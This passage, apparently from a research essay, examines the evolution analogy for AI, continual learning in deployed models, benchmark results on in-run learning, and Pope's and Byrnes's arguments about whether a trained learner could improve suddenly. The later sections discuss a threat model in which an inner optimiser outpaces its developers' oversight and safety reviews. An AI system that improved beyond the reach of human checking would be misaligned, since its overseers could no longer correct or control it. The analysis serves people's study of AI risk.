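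A commenter expected the penalty to be far below tenfold for almost any algorithm people care about. Designers can choose a network that suits fast hardware, and training can then find ways to use the available operations. A chip with separate blocks for two algorithms wastes at most about half its area, so a larger penalty would require at least three algorithms. Byrnes replied that an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, is badly suited to searching a tree of possible moves, because the search involves storing positions, returning to them and updating them. If the remedy is a better network design, then people are inventing better learning algorithms, as he had predicted.

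Neither of them measured the penalty. Systems that write and run ordinary programs have since avoided part of it, because they can, for example, call a sorting routine when they need to sort a list. The penalty matters only if someone has a faster alternative. Byrnes accepts that the search might still produce the algorithm first if people turn out not to be clever enough to design it themselves.

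### Other ways to match brains with AI

Byrnes prefers to compare the genome to the source code for training and running an AI system, within-lifetime learning to training, and an adult's thoughts and actions to the trained system. Evolution then corresponds to the engineers who write the code. One commenter suggested comparing evolution instead to competition among software libraries, in which better code spreads through an industry over thousands of days.

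The comparison accounts well for size, since source code, like a genome, is tiny next to what the finished system knows. It also relies less on an undirected search. But it explains in-context learning poorly, because it matches this learning with an adult's thinking. That is an odd match for a trained language model learning new things while it runs, by a method that doesn't appear in its source code.

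Pope also compares AI training to a human lifetime, but he is more interested in what happened when human circumstances changed. He rejects the usual story, in which evolution trained people on the savannah and then deployed them in cities, because nobody alive today was trained on the savannah. He argues that each brain learns from its own rewards and mistaken predictions, so ancestral and modern humans are separate training runs of nearly the same system on different data. The difference in their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of how one trained AI system would behave in a new environment. This seems right about what each person learns, but inborn drives, such as a taste for sugar, came from the earlier environment and persist in the new one.

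Karpathy places pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, somewhere between evolution and a lifetime of learning. He told Patel that it is a "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot built in, from which reinforcement learning can continue. Patel objected that evolution provides a way to find knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed, but replied that pretraining both fills the network with facts and forms the circuits that make in-context learning possible. He suspects that the facts get in the way and would like to remove many of them, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". If that worked, the result would resemble the inner learner of the evolutionary argument much more than today's models do.

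The comparisons lead to different expectations about learning after release.

| Comparison | Counterpart of natural selection | Counterpart of a lifetime | Where learning after release should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analogy | Gradient descent | Deployment | In activations and notes, by a procedure that training found |
| Byrnes | Engineers writing code | Training, which continues in use | In the weights, by a procedure that people wrote |
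| Pope | Nothing close | A training run | In further training, perhaps on data the system gathered itself |
| Karpathy | Pretraining, roughly | Reinforcement learning and work in context | In the context at first; lasting learning is still missing |

Karpathy was describing the systems of late 2025, which he thought could not simply be told something and remember it. The original analogy and Byrnes's lead to the most different predictions for a system whose weights stay frozen for months while it keeps notes on everything it does. Under the original analogy, the system could keep building new ideas on its earlier ones. Byrnes would expect it to slow down as the notes pile up, and its developers to start training it again.

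## How much current models learn after training

A released model can gain knowledge from text in its context, from notes it keeps, from a database that software searches for it, or through changes to its weights. These routes differ in how long the knowledge lasts and in where the learning procedure came from. Only a procedure that training produced fits the comparison with evolution.

### Routes of learning after release

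A model's *context* is all the text it can work with at once, including what it has written itself. Training produced the ability to learn from context, so this route fits the comparison best. But the knowledge exists only in activations, which normally disappear when the session ends. Context also has a limit, measured in tokens. *Cartridges* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, gives limits of 1 million tokens for Google's Gemini 2.5 and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4. The entire code of NumPy, a standard library for numerical computing, is 9.3 million tokens.

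The stored activations for a long context take up a lot of memory, and Hazy Research found a way to compress them. The model generates and answers questions about a long text, and a training procedure uses the results to fit a much smaller set of stored activations, which works as well as the full set in 38.6 times less memory. People can save and reload this set, so the knowledge lasts, but people designed the procedure. In Memento, a method from Microsoft, the model does the compressing itself. Within a single run, it writes a short summary of each block of its reasoning and then continues without the original block.

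*Notes* last as long as the files that hold them. For example, a coding agent may begin every session by reading a short file about the project. As with MAGE, training supplies only part of the learning procedure, because engineers usually decide when the model writes notes and which ones it sees next time.

In *retrieval*, software searches a database and adds relevant passages to the context. *Teaching AI to learn*, an early-2026 article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that Anthropic's model Claude uses a separate database to remember its users. The stored material can last indefinitely, and engineers design most of the retrieval procedure. Byrnes doubts that retrieval can replace understanding. He imagines giving someone from 30,000 BC a database of 1,000 textbooks and asking for a cheaper laser scanner. Every passage would contain terms the person didn't know, and learning them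 would take years.

*Weight changes* also last, and they can alter how a model handles any input. People nearly always write the procedure for making them, so this is engineered weight updating. Its main difficulty is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites the weights that supported older abilities. To reduce forgetting, developers can mix old data in with the new or use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares LoRA to sticky notes in a cookbook, because it can amend what a model already knows but could hardly teach it an entirely different subject.

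According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, no frontier model learns by changing its weights while in use. The programming-tool company Cursor has come fairly close with its Composer model, which it has trained on data from live use and updated as often as every five hours. Cursor's engineers run that training, though, and the weights stay fixed between updates.

### A model that has never seen linear algebra

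In March 2026 Byrnes argued that no amount of context or note-taking can give a model with fixed weights what he calls "real" continual learning. His examples are AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing millions of games against itself, and a person who spends 20 years becoming an expert. Both acquire new ways of thinking about their subject, which make further ones possible. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those 20 years, and no context could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

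Byrnes imagines a language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model then gets several linear algebra textbooks in its context and has to answer hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. The subject consists of many concepts that depend on one another, such as matrices, determinants and eigenvectors, so most sentences in the textbooks link one unfamiliar idea to another. The connections in a student's brain change as she studies, and after some weeks the same sentences make sense to her, but the model's weights would stay the same however often it read them.

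The technical part of his argument is that the number of layers in a transformer limits how many steps of reasoning can build on one another in a single *forward pass*, which is a token's trip through all the layers. A layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from higher layers. For instance, layer 4 at token 72 cannot use what layer 7 worked out at token 12. If a network had 80 layers and needed four of them to work out each new concept from the one before, it could build at most 20 new concepts on one another, however long the textbook was.

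A commenter called Alex replied that a model can get around this limit by writing. Each token it produces goes back in at the first layer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow up to 800,000 layers of computation in sequence. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself, and keep the activations from that explanation. Later passes could look up the concept in those activations instead of relying on changed weights. Alex thought reinforcement learning could train a model to write such explanations, and to try another when the first didn't help.

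Byrnes answered that the model's own writing only extends the textbook. Each pass must still turn those words into a useful next token with the same weights and the same number of layers. If this model cannot understand eigenvectors within one pass from any textbook, it cannot do so from its own notes either. Alex agreed that this would settle the matter if no text could make that possible, and that current models would fail the test. But Alex still thought it plausible that a suitable text exists for some near-future model, even if finding it were messy and very inefficient.

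The architecture limits what a model can do in a single pass, but Byrnes's further claim that no text could bring a new concept within that limit is a conjecture. A good explanation can shorten the chain of concepts. For example, describing an eigenvector as a direction that a transformation only stretches requires ideas about directions and stretching that the model would have from ordinary text. A hard question that draws on many such ideas at once would lengthen the chain again.

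Another commenter pointed out that the first layer can use the network's work from an earlier step only through the single token chosen at that step. At 17 bits per token, 10,000 tokens carry about 21 kilobytes, which is plenty for a set of definitions, so the harder problem is probably unpacking them quickly enough. A third participant suggested that the weights need only contain a rule for learning, while the activations come to hold the new concepts. The networks that learned which lever gave more reward worked this way, but what they had to learn was very simple.

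Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes cites indirect evidence that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data and that models struggle with large, unusual private codebases. Both observations fit his view, but they also fit the milder view that models do learn from long contexts, though poorly.

Byrnes makes a related argument about imitation. Suppose a transformer trains on records of another network learning to play a video game, and its weights are then frozen. To keep improving as its teacher would have, it would have to reproduce in its activations what the teacher achieved through millions of weight changes, which Byrnes thinks is impossible in practice. The commenter glazgogabgolab cited experiments with agents trained on such records. Byrnes proposed ending the records before the teacher reaches its best performance, to test whether the student goes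 on to surpass every performance in the records. glazgogabgolab had read one graph as showing this, but later agreed that it didn't. Another reader trained a small network to copy a standard strategy for lever-pulling problems over 50 pulls, and reported that it kept learning until the 100th. This suggests that a network can keep learning a little beyond the length of its training examples, but 100 pulls is still far from millions of steps.

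None of this rules out a system whose weights continue to change, which is the kind Byrnes expects developers to build.

### Notes as a substitute

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the opposite case, that context and notes can replace weight changes for most practical purposes. After each task a model would write a few short memories, which stay in its context from then on, and detailed documentation, which it could consult when necessary. Suppose the context holds 1 million tokens and each task needs half of it. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, the other half lasts

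500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

The estimate of 1,000 tokens per task is deliberately high. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. By then, the post suggests, the developer may have released a better model that can compress the old memories and has more room for new ones.

The post explains the poor quality of current notes by the difficulty of writing them. A model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and how that copy would react to a given note. Its proposed remedy is to let fresh copies use the notes on later tasks and to reward the model for the copies' results, with a penalty for length:

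R = s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n − λ × (length of the notes),

where each s is a score on one task and λ sets the size of the penalty. Some of the later tasks would be unrelated to the first, so that the copies also learned when to ignore a note. This is an untested sketch, but it resembles the training of MAGE, and it would bring note-taking closer to the evolutionary argument. Training, instead of an engineer's instructions, would determine what was worth keeping.

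Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* adds that a model could use idle time to connect new information with what it already knows. *Prosaic Continual Learning* is nevertheless compatible with much of Byrnes's argument, because it expects real gains in intelligence to come only with the next generation of models. The notes it describes are meant to supply facts about a particular job. An employee who knows a company's files and preferences may be very useful without having learned a new way to think, so the two sides are partly describing different kinds of learning.

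### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns within a single run, using unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50 per cent when the benchmark was released in March. In September, OpenAI's new model scored 62.7 per cent, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

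That score came from the Standard harness. A *harness* is the software around a model that handles its inputs, memory and tools. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for managing context. Handling context differently raised the same model's score by 37 percentage points. The foundation treats the Standard result as the like-for-like figure. The higher score reflects both the model's ability and its developer's software, so it isn't comparable with the March figure as a measure of progress.

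Most of the rise since March happened during training, because the two scores belong to different models. But the later model is evidently much better at learning these games while it plays them, so it is hard to argue that models with frozen weights only repeat what they have stored. This improvement doesn't refute Byrnes, whose claim is about knowledge that builds on itself for years.

It is also unclear how far learning carries over from one run to the next. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) mentions a harness that keeps notes on each game between runs. It has reached the maximum score on the benchmark's public games, but nobody has tested it on other games.

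### Learning from one task to the next

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether systems improve over a series of related tasks in six subjects, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one test, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure labels, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory searches per question and earns a higher reward for making fewer. A model that works out the database's conventions early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

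To separate learning from existing ability, the researchers also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions. They then calculated

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without),

where r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without memory and r_max is the highest possible reward. A system that scores 40 without memory and 55 with it, out of 100, has a gain of 25 per cent.

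The best result was close to that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4 per cent simply by keeping the whole history in its context. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, using the same model, gained 23.9 per cent. ACE, a system that updates a written "playbook" after each question, gained 8.6 per cent with GPT-5.4 and cost more than any other system.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems, but their figures support this less firmly than their wording suggests. With GPT-5.4, a memory system called Mem0 gained 20.2 per cent and plain context 20.1, while a notepad that the model maintained itself gained 7.8. The systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback contradicted them. In tasks based on medical studies they learned almost nothing, apparently because coincidental patterns misled them. The researchers tested series of only tens of problems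 and no method that changes weights.

Lenton and colleagues did compare notes with weight changes. They used puzzles from the first edition of ARC, in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. A system worked through 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule returned after a gap with a new grid, so repeating an old answer didn't work. The system could ask for examples or submit guesses, and each example or wrong guess used up part of a fixed budget. Afterwards the researchers froze the system and tested it on fresh puzzles with the same rules and on 100 puzzles with new ones. They measured how much less of the budget it used than a copy that had kept nothing.

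The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model.

| What the system kept | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Every example it had bought | 37% | −1% |
| A tested program for each rule | 65% | 3% |
| Notes by a stronger model, with expert guidance for both | 34% | None measurable |
| Changed weights | 57% | 29% |

The harnesses caused much of the trouble with notes. A larger model, GLM-5.3 Flash, wrote down a rule for every puzzle type, but its harness displayed only six notes at once and selected them without information about which puzzle came next. The right rule appeared only 40 out of 154 times. When the researchers told three harnesses running GPT-6 Luna to write, check and save a program for each rule, the savings on familiar rules rose to between 62 and 72 per cent. This supports the view that better note-keeping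 could help a lot.

But no kind of note helped measurably with new rules, even though the familiar and new puzzles use the same basic operations, which a system could have recorded and reused. Only training the weights did, using a method called DAgger. A stronger teacher shows what it would have done in situations the student has reached, and gradient steps move the student towards the teacher's choice.

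Some of the student's improvement came from learning to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles with the harness and 31 without it. Afterwards it solved between 47 and 52, so it had probably learned something about the puzzles as well. But it was learning skills that its teacher already had, and the teacher also had expert guidance. The experiment is good evidence that weights can store general skills that notes fail to convey, at least for a small model, but much weaker evidence that a system could develop new knowledge alone.

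Other benchmarks test longer or more realistic work. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes FutureSim, by Goel and colleagues, in which a model forecasts world events while news arrives in chronological order. The same paper gives agents a sequence of machine-learning projects and measures how earlier projects affect their starting point, experiments and final results on later ones. In *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents do office-style work and must pass each level to reach the next. In one setting, an agent that fails gets feedback and one more try. The benchmark's developers conclude that continual learning remains a key challenge for current harnesses.

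### Changing weights during use

Some newer methods combine a learning procedure that people wrote with one that training has shaped. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes TTT-E2E, in which a model with 3 billion weights changes some of them as it reads. The model can attend directly to only the latest 8,000 tokens, so any information it keeps from earlier tokens has to be stored in the weights. As in MAML, people wrote the update rule, and training in two loops prepared the model to learn well with it.

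NVIDIA reports that at 128,000 tokens TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than a model with attention over the whole context. It ran 2.7 times faster at that length and 35 times faster at 2 million tokens. These results show that weight updates can efficiently substitute for attention over a long context, but not that a model can build up expertise over many documents. The updates are lost after each document unless someone saves them.

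In Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI presented in February 2026, a second network is trained to produce LoRA weights directly from new material, without the many steps of fine-tuning usually needed. Like the opponent-shaping system with its frozen meta-network, it uses a learned procedure to change weights, but here the weights belong to a language model. The commenter mishka raised it as a challenge to Byrnes, who replied that it still wasn't the kind of continual learning he meant. It might be a better example if a system could apply such updates repeatedly and use each one to learn more from the next.

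Google's Titans puts a small memory module beside a frozen main model. The module changes its own weights when it receives unexpected input. Google's later Nested Learning changes some layers quickly and others slowly to protect older knowledge. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making models forget a little less. He thinks a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data, work out what problem it was solving and add the result to what it already knew.

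No existing method does well at everything. In 2026, researchers tested several methods on the same changing sequences of language tasks. Methods that revised the prompt adapted quickly to each stage but did worse on later ones. Training a model on its own or another model's outputs built up knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best, though unreliable rewards easily disrupted it. Compressing the context saved resources but did little to help models learn new tasks.

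### Contexts and training corpora

Real models come close to the imagined case of a system that reads a millionth as much after training as during it. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 1.5 million times the 10 million that Llama 4 can hold in its context. TTT-E2E's main training used 164 billion tokens, about 1.3 million times the 128,000 in its longest texts.

Repeated use could narrow the gap, especially if a system learned from many people at once. In *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the investor Sequoia Capital, Dan Biderman of the start-up Engram predicts that people will soon generate tens of millions of tokens a day. At 30 million a day, one person would need about 1,400 years to match Llama 3's training data, but 1,000 people would need 500 days. Much of that text would be repetitive, and some would come from the model itself, so it would contain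 far less new knowledge than the total suggests.

Lenton and colleagues found some benefit from pooling across users. Training the weights on two users with different puzzles raised the saving on new rules from 29 to 40 per cent, and with four users the saving was 39 per cent. A system that acquired most of its knowledge after release would therefore probably learn from many users together, which makes it less like one animal learning during its lifetime.

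### What developers expect

Developers have disagreed about how hard continual learning will be. Transformer reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle to general intelligence. Ali Behrouz, lead author on Google's Nested Learning work, thought his method might already be enough, but doubted it.

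The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. Amodei has suggested that longer contexts might be sufficient, and Byrnes wrote his argument partly in reply. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has said that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If the goal is a model that remembers a company's procedures for several months, Amodei and Lambert may well be right. Biderman wants models to keep notes and also update their weights, because he thinks people return to their work with new intuitions as well as records of what happened. His company has a commercial interest in that approach.

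Published results from later in 2026 don't yet show the satisfying solution that Douglas predicted, although companies may have methods they haven't disclosed. Lenton and colleagues, whose employer builds agent systems, expect harnesses to keep fewer files and do more to train the models inside them. Models would then learn more from their work than they do now, but mostly through a procedure that people had written.

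## Whether a deployed learner would improve suddenly

A deployed system that kept what it learned might get a little better each month, or it might improve so quickly that its developers could not keep up. The fourth premise, that a learner produced by training would improve much faster than training had improved it, implies something like the second outcome. Human history looks like a precedent, because farming began only about 12,000 years ago and writing about 6,000 years ago, in a species some 300,000 years old. Pope agrees that human abilities jumped, but he attributes the jump to a cause that he doesn't find in AI development.

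### Learning that died with the learner

Pope starts by noting that an animal's brain makes an enormous number of small changes during its life, and that death wipes out nearly all of them. Selection then shifts the species' mix of genes only slightly, so the next generation starts learning from almost the same point as the last. Humans escaped this when culture began to pass on part of what each generation learned. Children could then learn from better material than their parents had, so learning in brains, which had always been much faster than selection, began to accumulate across generations.

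Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. His figure of two brain updates a second comes to about 1.26 billion updates in 20 years. If one part in 10,000 of this learning becomes a lasting part of human culture, each generation adds about 126,000 updates' worth of knowledge, while natural selection takes a single step.

The calculation has three inputs:

speed ratio = N × f × v,

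where N is the number of updates in a lifetime, f is the fraction that culture keeps, and v is the value of one brain update compared with one generation of selection. Pope sets v at 1 and suspects that this is too low. He chose f as a cautious guess. If f were one in a million and v were 0.01, the ratio would be only about 13.

We can convert f into hours. At two updates a second, 126,000 updates take 17.5 hours, so Pope assumes that a person adds 17.5 hours of lasting new learning to human culture. That seems generous for one person, because most of what people learn is either old, such as how to speak, or of no use to anyone else, such as where they left a tool. But the calculation counts only one brain, and a community of 1,000 people would reach the same total if each added about a minute. So the claim that culture can outpace genetic evolution is fairly safe, although the figure of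 100,000 is not.

We also can't tell from the ratio how abruptly the change came. Pope attributes the abruptness to f, which was close to zero for other animals and then rose. He thinks individual brains had been improving smoothly, but that these improvements made little difference until knowledge could build up across generations.

"Abruptly" here means quickly compared with selection. About 600 generations of 20 years separate the first farmers from people today, and hardly anyone who lived through the change would have noticed it. An AI system could likewise improve far faster than training had improved it and still give its developers years to respond, or improve only a few times faster and still be too fast for a yearly safety review. The danger depends on how fast the learner improves relative to how fast people can check it, whereas the fourth premise compares the learner only with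 the outer process.

### What a developer would have to repeat

Pope lists three things an AI developer would have to do to get a jump for the same reasons that humans did:

1. Deliberately build an obvious inner optimiser whose own training objective leaves out human values.
2. Give it roughly a billion times as much optimisation power as the outer optimiser.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimiser.

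He compares this to a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have no reason to fear that their own cars will blow up in the same way.

Developers, he argues, already do the opposite of what evolution did. They spend most of their computing power on one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power, and Pope doubts that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used as much as the final run. Developers do usually train each new model from scratch, which looks like the waste that culture ended, but each model also uses far more computing power than the one before. If every run uses k times as much as its predecessor, then perfect reuse of all the earlier runs would multiply what is available by only

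1 + 1/k + 1/k² + … = k/(k − 1).

For k = 10 that is 1.11, and for k = 3 it is 1.5. Neither comes close to a billion.

One critic called the conditions arbitrary, arguing that an inner optimiser would have the same effects whether or not anyone had built it deliberately, and that it could outpace its developers with much less than a billionfold advantage. Pope answered that he had listed what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way AI could improve suddenly. That reply is fair, but it narrows his conclusion. He has given reasons to doubt a repeat of human evolution, and a sudden improvement with some other cause needs a separate argument.

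His two levels also differ from those in the fourth premise. His outer level is the engineers' search over designs and settings, and his inner level is the training run. In the premise, gradient descent is the outer level and the inner level is whatever the network does afterwards. With the premise's levels, the second and third conditions look less outlandish. Once developers freeze the weights, gradient descent takes no more steps, however long the system runs. At 50 tokens a second, one copy would produce 1.26 billion tokens in 292 days, and 1,000 copies would produce as many in about seven hours. A token isn't equivalent to a brain update, but by this crude count ordinary deployment already has a ratio of inner to outer steps like evolution's. Deployment differs from human history in that most of its steps don't build on one another, and people can watch the system and switch it off.

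A commenter on Pope's post asked whether reinforcement learning on very long chains of reasoning already meets his conditions. A reply pointed out that gradient steps can respond to the content of a chain, whereas selection cannot write an animal's experiences into its genome. It added that each new chain comes from a model that keeps everything it learned in training, while each animal has to start again. A chain of 100,000 tokens between gradient steps is also more than 10,000 times shorter than a lifetime of 1.26 billion updates.

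### Removing the inner loop

Pope cites an experiment in which researchers removed most of MAML's inner loop, the few gradient steps that adapt its starting weights to a new task, with little loss in performance. *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu et al., 2019) considers two explanations for why MAML works. The inner steps might make large, useful changes to the network, or the starting weights might already contain features that suit the new task.

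In their main test, the network had to sort photographs into five unfamiliar categories after seeing one or five labelled examples of each. Guessing would score 20 per cent. Four layers extracted features and a final layer, the head, assigned the labels. When the researchers froze the four feature layers during testing, so that only the head could adapt, accuracy fell slightly, from 46.9 to 46.3 per cent with one example per category and from 63.1 to 61.0 per cent with five.

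| What adapts to a new task | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| The whole network, in training and testing (MAML) | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| Only the head, in training and testing | 46.7% | 61.5% |
| The head in training, nothing in testing | 48.0% | 62.2% |
| Nothing in training or testing | 38.3% | 43.0% |
| Nothing, with random, untrained features | 32.9% | 43.2% |

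The first three rows support Pope. Adapting only the head also made each training step 1.7 times faster and each test step 4.1 times faster. Pope adds that researchers got about the same performance without any inner loop, but this is true only for testing. When Raghu and colleagues removed the inner loop from training too, accuracy with five examples fell by 19 points, to about the level of random features. The loop had helped the network learn good features during training, even though the trained network didn't need it.

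The network in the third row still learned from the new examples. It compared each new picture with the labelled ones and relied most on the labels of those with similar features. So it still needed information about the task, even though its weights didn't have to change.

The new categories were also not very different from the old ones. Raghu and colleagues note that they mainly used standard benchmarks and that other datasets might require more rapid learning. *Meta-ticket* (2022) cites some evidence for this. BOIL, a variant in which the inner loop changes the feature layers instead of the head, did better than both MAML and the head-only version when the test pictures came from a different dataset.

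*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment in which the inner loop mattered a great deal. The paper's system, TTT-E2E, changes some of its weights as it reads. The researchers first tested the idea on a transformer without attention, which predicted each token from only the one before it. It could remember earlier text only by taking a gradient step after each token to reduce its error in predicting that token. These steps barely helped when the weights came from ordinary training. The researchers then changed the outer loop to minimise the error the network made while it was updating itself. The same kind of step now brought the network almost level with one that had full attention.

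The two studies are fairly consistent. Changing the weights after training adds little when the existing features already suit the new task, but it can add a lot when the necessary information arrives later and the system has no other way to retain it. Pope's evidence is therefore weakest for the case the fourth premise is about, a system that meets things its training didn't cover. Still, TTT-E2E's proportions are far from evolution's, since it updates its weights only about once every 1,000 tokens, or around 128 times in a text of 128,000 tokens.

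### Whether other animals had the same channel

Another critic disputed Pope's biology, arguing that many animals pass on information without genes. Their young imitate them or learn from them, mothers affect offspring through hormones and the environment in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Ways around the loss of knowledge at death have evolved so often, the critic argued, that it would be odd if a gain of many thousandfold had gone unused until humans appeared. The critic also cited mirror neurons, which respond both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. They make up about 10 per cent of the neurons in some areas of the monkey brain, which suggests that monkeys could pass on a lot of information through imitation, although the role of these neurons in imitation is uncertain.

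Pope replied that these channels are saturated. They give every generation the same advantage over what its genes alone would provide. A young chimpanzee may learn from its mother to crack nuts, and its own young will learn much the same thing. Only humans have a channel through which knowledge keeps accumulating from one generation to the next.

A simple model shows how both of them could be partly right. Suppose each generation retains a share r of the knowledge it inherits and adds an amount a of its own:

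K_next = rK + a.

If r is below 1, the stock of knowledge stops growing when it reaches a/(1 − r). With a = 10, it levels off at 20 when r is 0.5, at 100 when r is 0.9 and at 1,000 when r is 0.99. If r is 1, it never levels off. Animals can therefore have real traditions that never build up into anything like science, as Pope says. But once r is close to 1, a small improvement in transmission can have a very large effect, and the model doesn't explain what caused the improvement.

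The critic thought the main thing missing from Pope's account was what caused the jump. If humans transmitted more data, then AI systems trained on much of the internet already have the benefit. If the decisive step was something like symbolic language, it let humans send far more information through an existing channel, as a modem does with an old telephone line, and such an improvement can arrive all at once. Ideas may also have begun to spread like an epidemic, which takes off when each case causes slightly more than one other. Pope answered that his argument only needs unused learning capacity to be one necessary cause of the jump, and that others could have contributed. This is more defensible than his original claim that nothing else needed explaining, but it rules out less.

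A third account involves no special threshold. Selection may have begun to favour intelligence strongly only late in the history of life. Human abilities would then have risen steadily from that point, and the rise would look sudden only on a longer timescale. Developers have always selected AI systems for usefulness, so AI would have no such late start.

How much the human jump should affect a forecast depends on how likely it would have been without any general tendency for outer processes to produce suddenly improving learners. Call that chance q, and assume that the jump was certain if the tendency exists. For someone who gave the tendency a probability p beforehand, the new probability is

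p / [p + (1 − p)q].

A starting probability of 20 per cent stays the same if q is 1, rises to 33 per cent if q is 0.5 and reaches 71 per cent if q is 0.1. Pope puts q close to 1 because he thinks features specific to evolution made the jump almost inevitable. The critic who called his conditions arbitrary replied that millions of years of slow, steady human progress would have been evidence against sudden gains in AI, so the actual history must be at least slight evidence for them. This is right unless q is exactly 1. Since nobody has settled what made human culture take off, a modest shift towards the fourth premise seems reasonable, and Pope's title, which says that evolution provides no evidence, goes too far.

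### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes shares Pope's doubts about comparing evolution with AI training, but he thinks Pope has explained only one of three parts of human progress. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) lists these parts as generating and transmitting ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on those without limit. Humans transmit far more than other animals do, and language models are like humans in this respect. But a system that only absorbs and repeats ideas might spread nonsense as readily as knowledge.

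A learner can select ideas using outside evidence or a sense of whether they fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment. The chess version of AlphaZero had perfect outside evidence, because the rules determine who has won. Formal mathematics has Lean, a program that checks proofs, but people developed mathematics long before such programs existed. A group of mathematicians shut in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out with more mathematical knowledge and better judgement, although they received no new data. Law, economics and business strategy have no equivalent of Lean, so a system needs discernment to make progress in them on its own.

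In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models lacked the full combination to any significant degree. He didn't deny that they could judge ideas, since a chatbot can often spot a flaw in an argument, but he said their judgements didn't accumulate. A person who sees that a belief is wrong can drop it permanently, and scientists can leave it out of the next textbook, while a model's correction lasted only until its context ended. He allowed that unreleased systems might already be overcoming this limit.

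The 2026 experiments on continual learning suggest that the systems tested had only some of the abilities a deployed learner would need. Those tested by Asawa and colleagues often held on to early mistakes after feedback had contradicted them, which is a failure of selection. In the puzzles of Lenton and colleagues, notes did not measurably help with new rules, which is a failure of accumulation. Changes to the weights did help with new rules, but a stronger teacher had done the selecting.

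Byrnes quotes Pope's related condition that a system can teach itself in a field only if it is better at telling good outputs from bad than at producing good ones. Such a system can produce many answers, train on those it judges best, and repeat. In most fields, its judgments eventually stop tracking real quality, and the process stalls or goes wrong. Byrnes thinks this leaves out how the system's judgment can also improve along the way.

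Even if one system acquires all three parts, the change need not be sudden. Byrnes expects the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years. In an earlier exchange, another researcher argued that the path would be smoother still, because developers will adopt self-directed learning as soon as it beats ordinary training, when it will probably be only slightly better. On this view, a leap would require an unusually large advance in algorithms. Byrnes replied that someone looking for a new experiment could spend a week reading randomly chosen AI papers at exactly one word a second, or could spend it reading what they like, stopping to think and going back over what confused them. The second is obviously better, so self-directed learning has a lot to offer, but the first version to work may offer only part of it. Half-working versions would have commercial value,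 which is a good reason to expect several of them first.

### Pooling what copies learn

Pope says AI development has no counterpart to the knowledge that animals lost at death, but deployment may have one. A model can spend hours working out how a company's software behaves, and most of that is lost when the session ends unless something has saved it. Thousands of other copies may be working out the same things. The critic who questioned Pope's biology made a similar point about GPT-4, saying that what it learns in one chat doesn't carry over to the next. Memory features have since saved some of this learning, but usually for one user or project.

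Pooling what each copy learns would remove a bottleneck much like the one culture removed. To estimate roughly how much is being lost, suppose a service handles 100 million sessions a day, each 10,000 tokens long. In 180 days it processes 180 trillion tokens, 12 times the 15 trillion on which Meta trained Llama 3. These are invented round numbers, but even a service ten times busier would process only about 120 times the training data. If only one part in 10,000 is new and worth keeping, as in Pope's estimate for people, the 180 trillion tokens shrink to 18 billion, about a tenth of one per cent of the training data. Judged by volume, Pope is right that AI has no hidden billionfold reserve.

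Volume is a poor measure of rare discoveries, though. Suppose one session in a million produces a useful new technique. A single copy that handles ten sessions a day would need about 270 years to find one. The whole service, handling 100 million sessions a day, would find 100 a day, and its developers could add each one to every copy with a single update. People have never been able to share techniques this way, because each person has to learn them separately.

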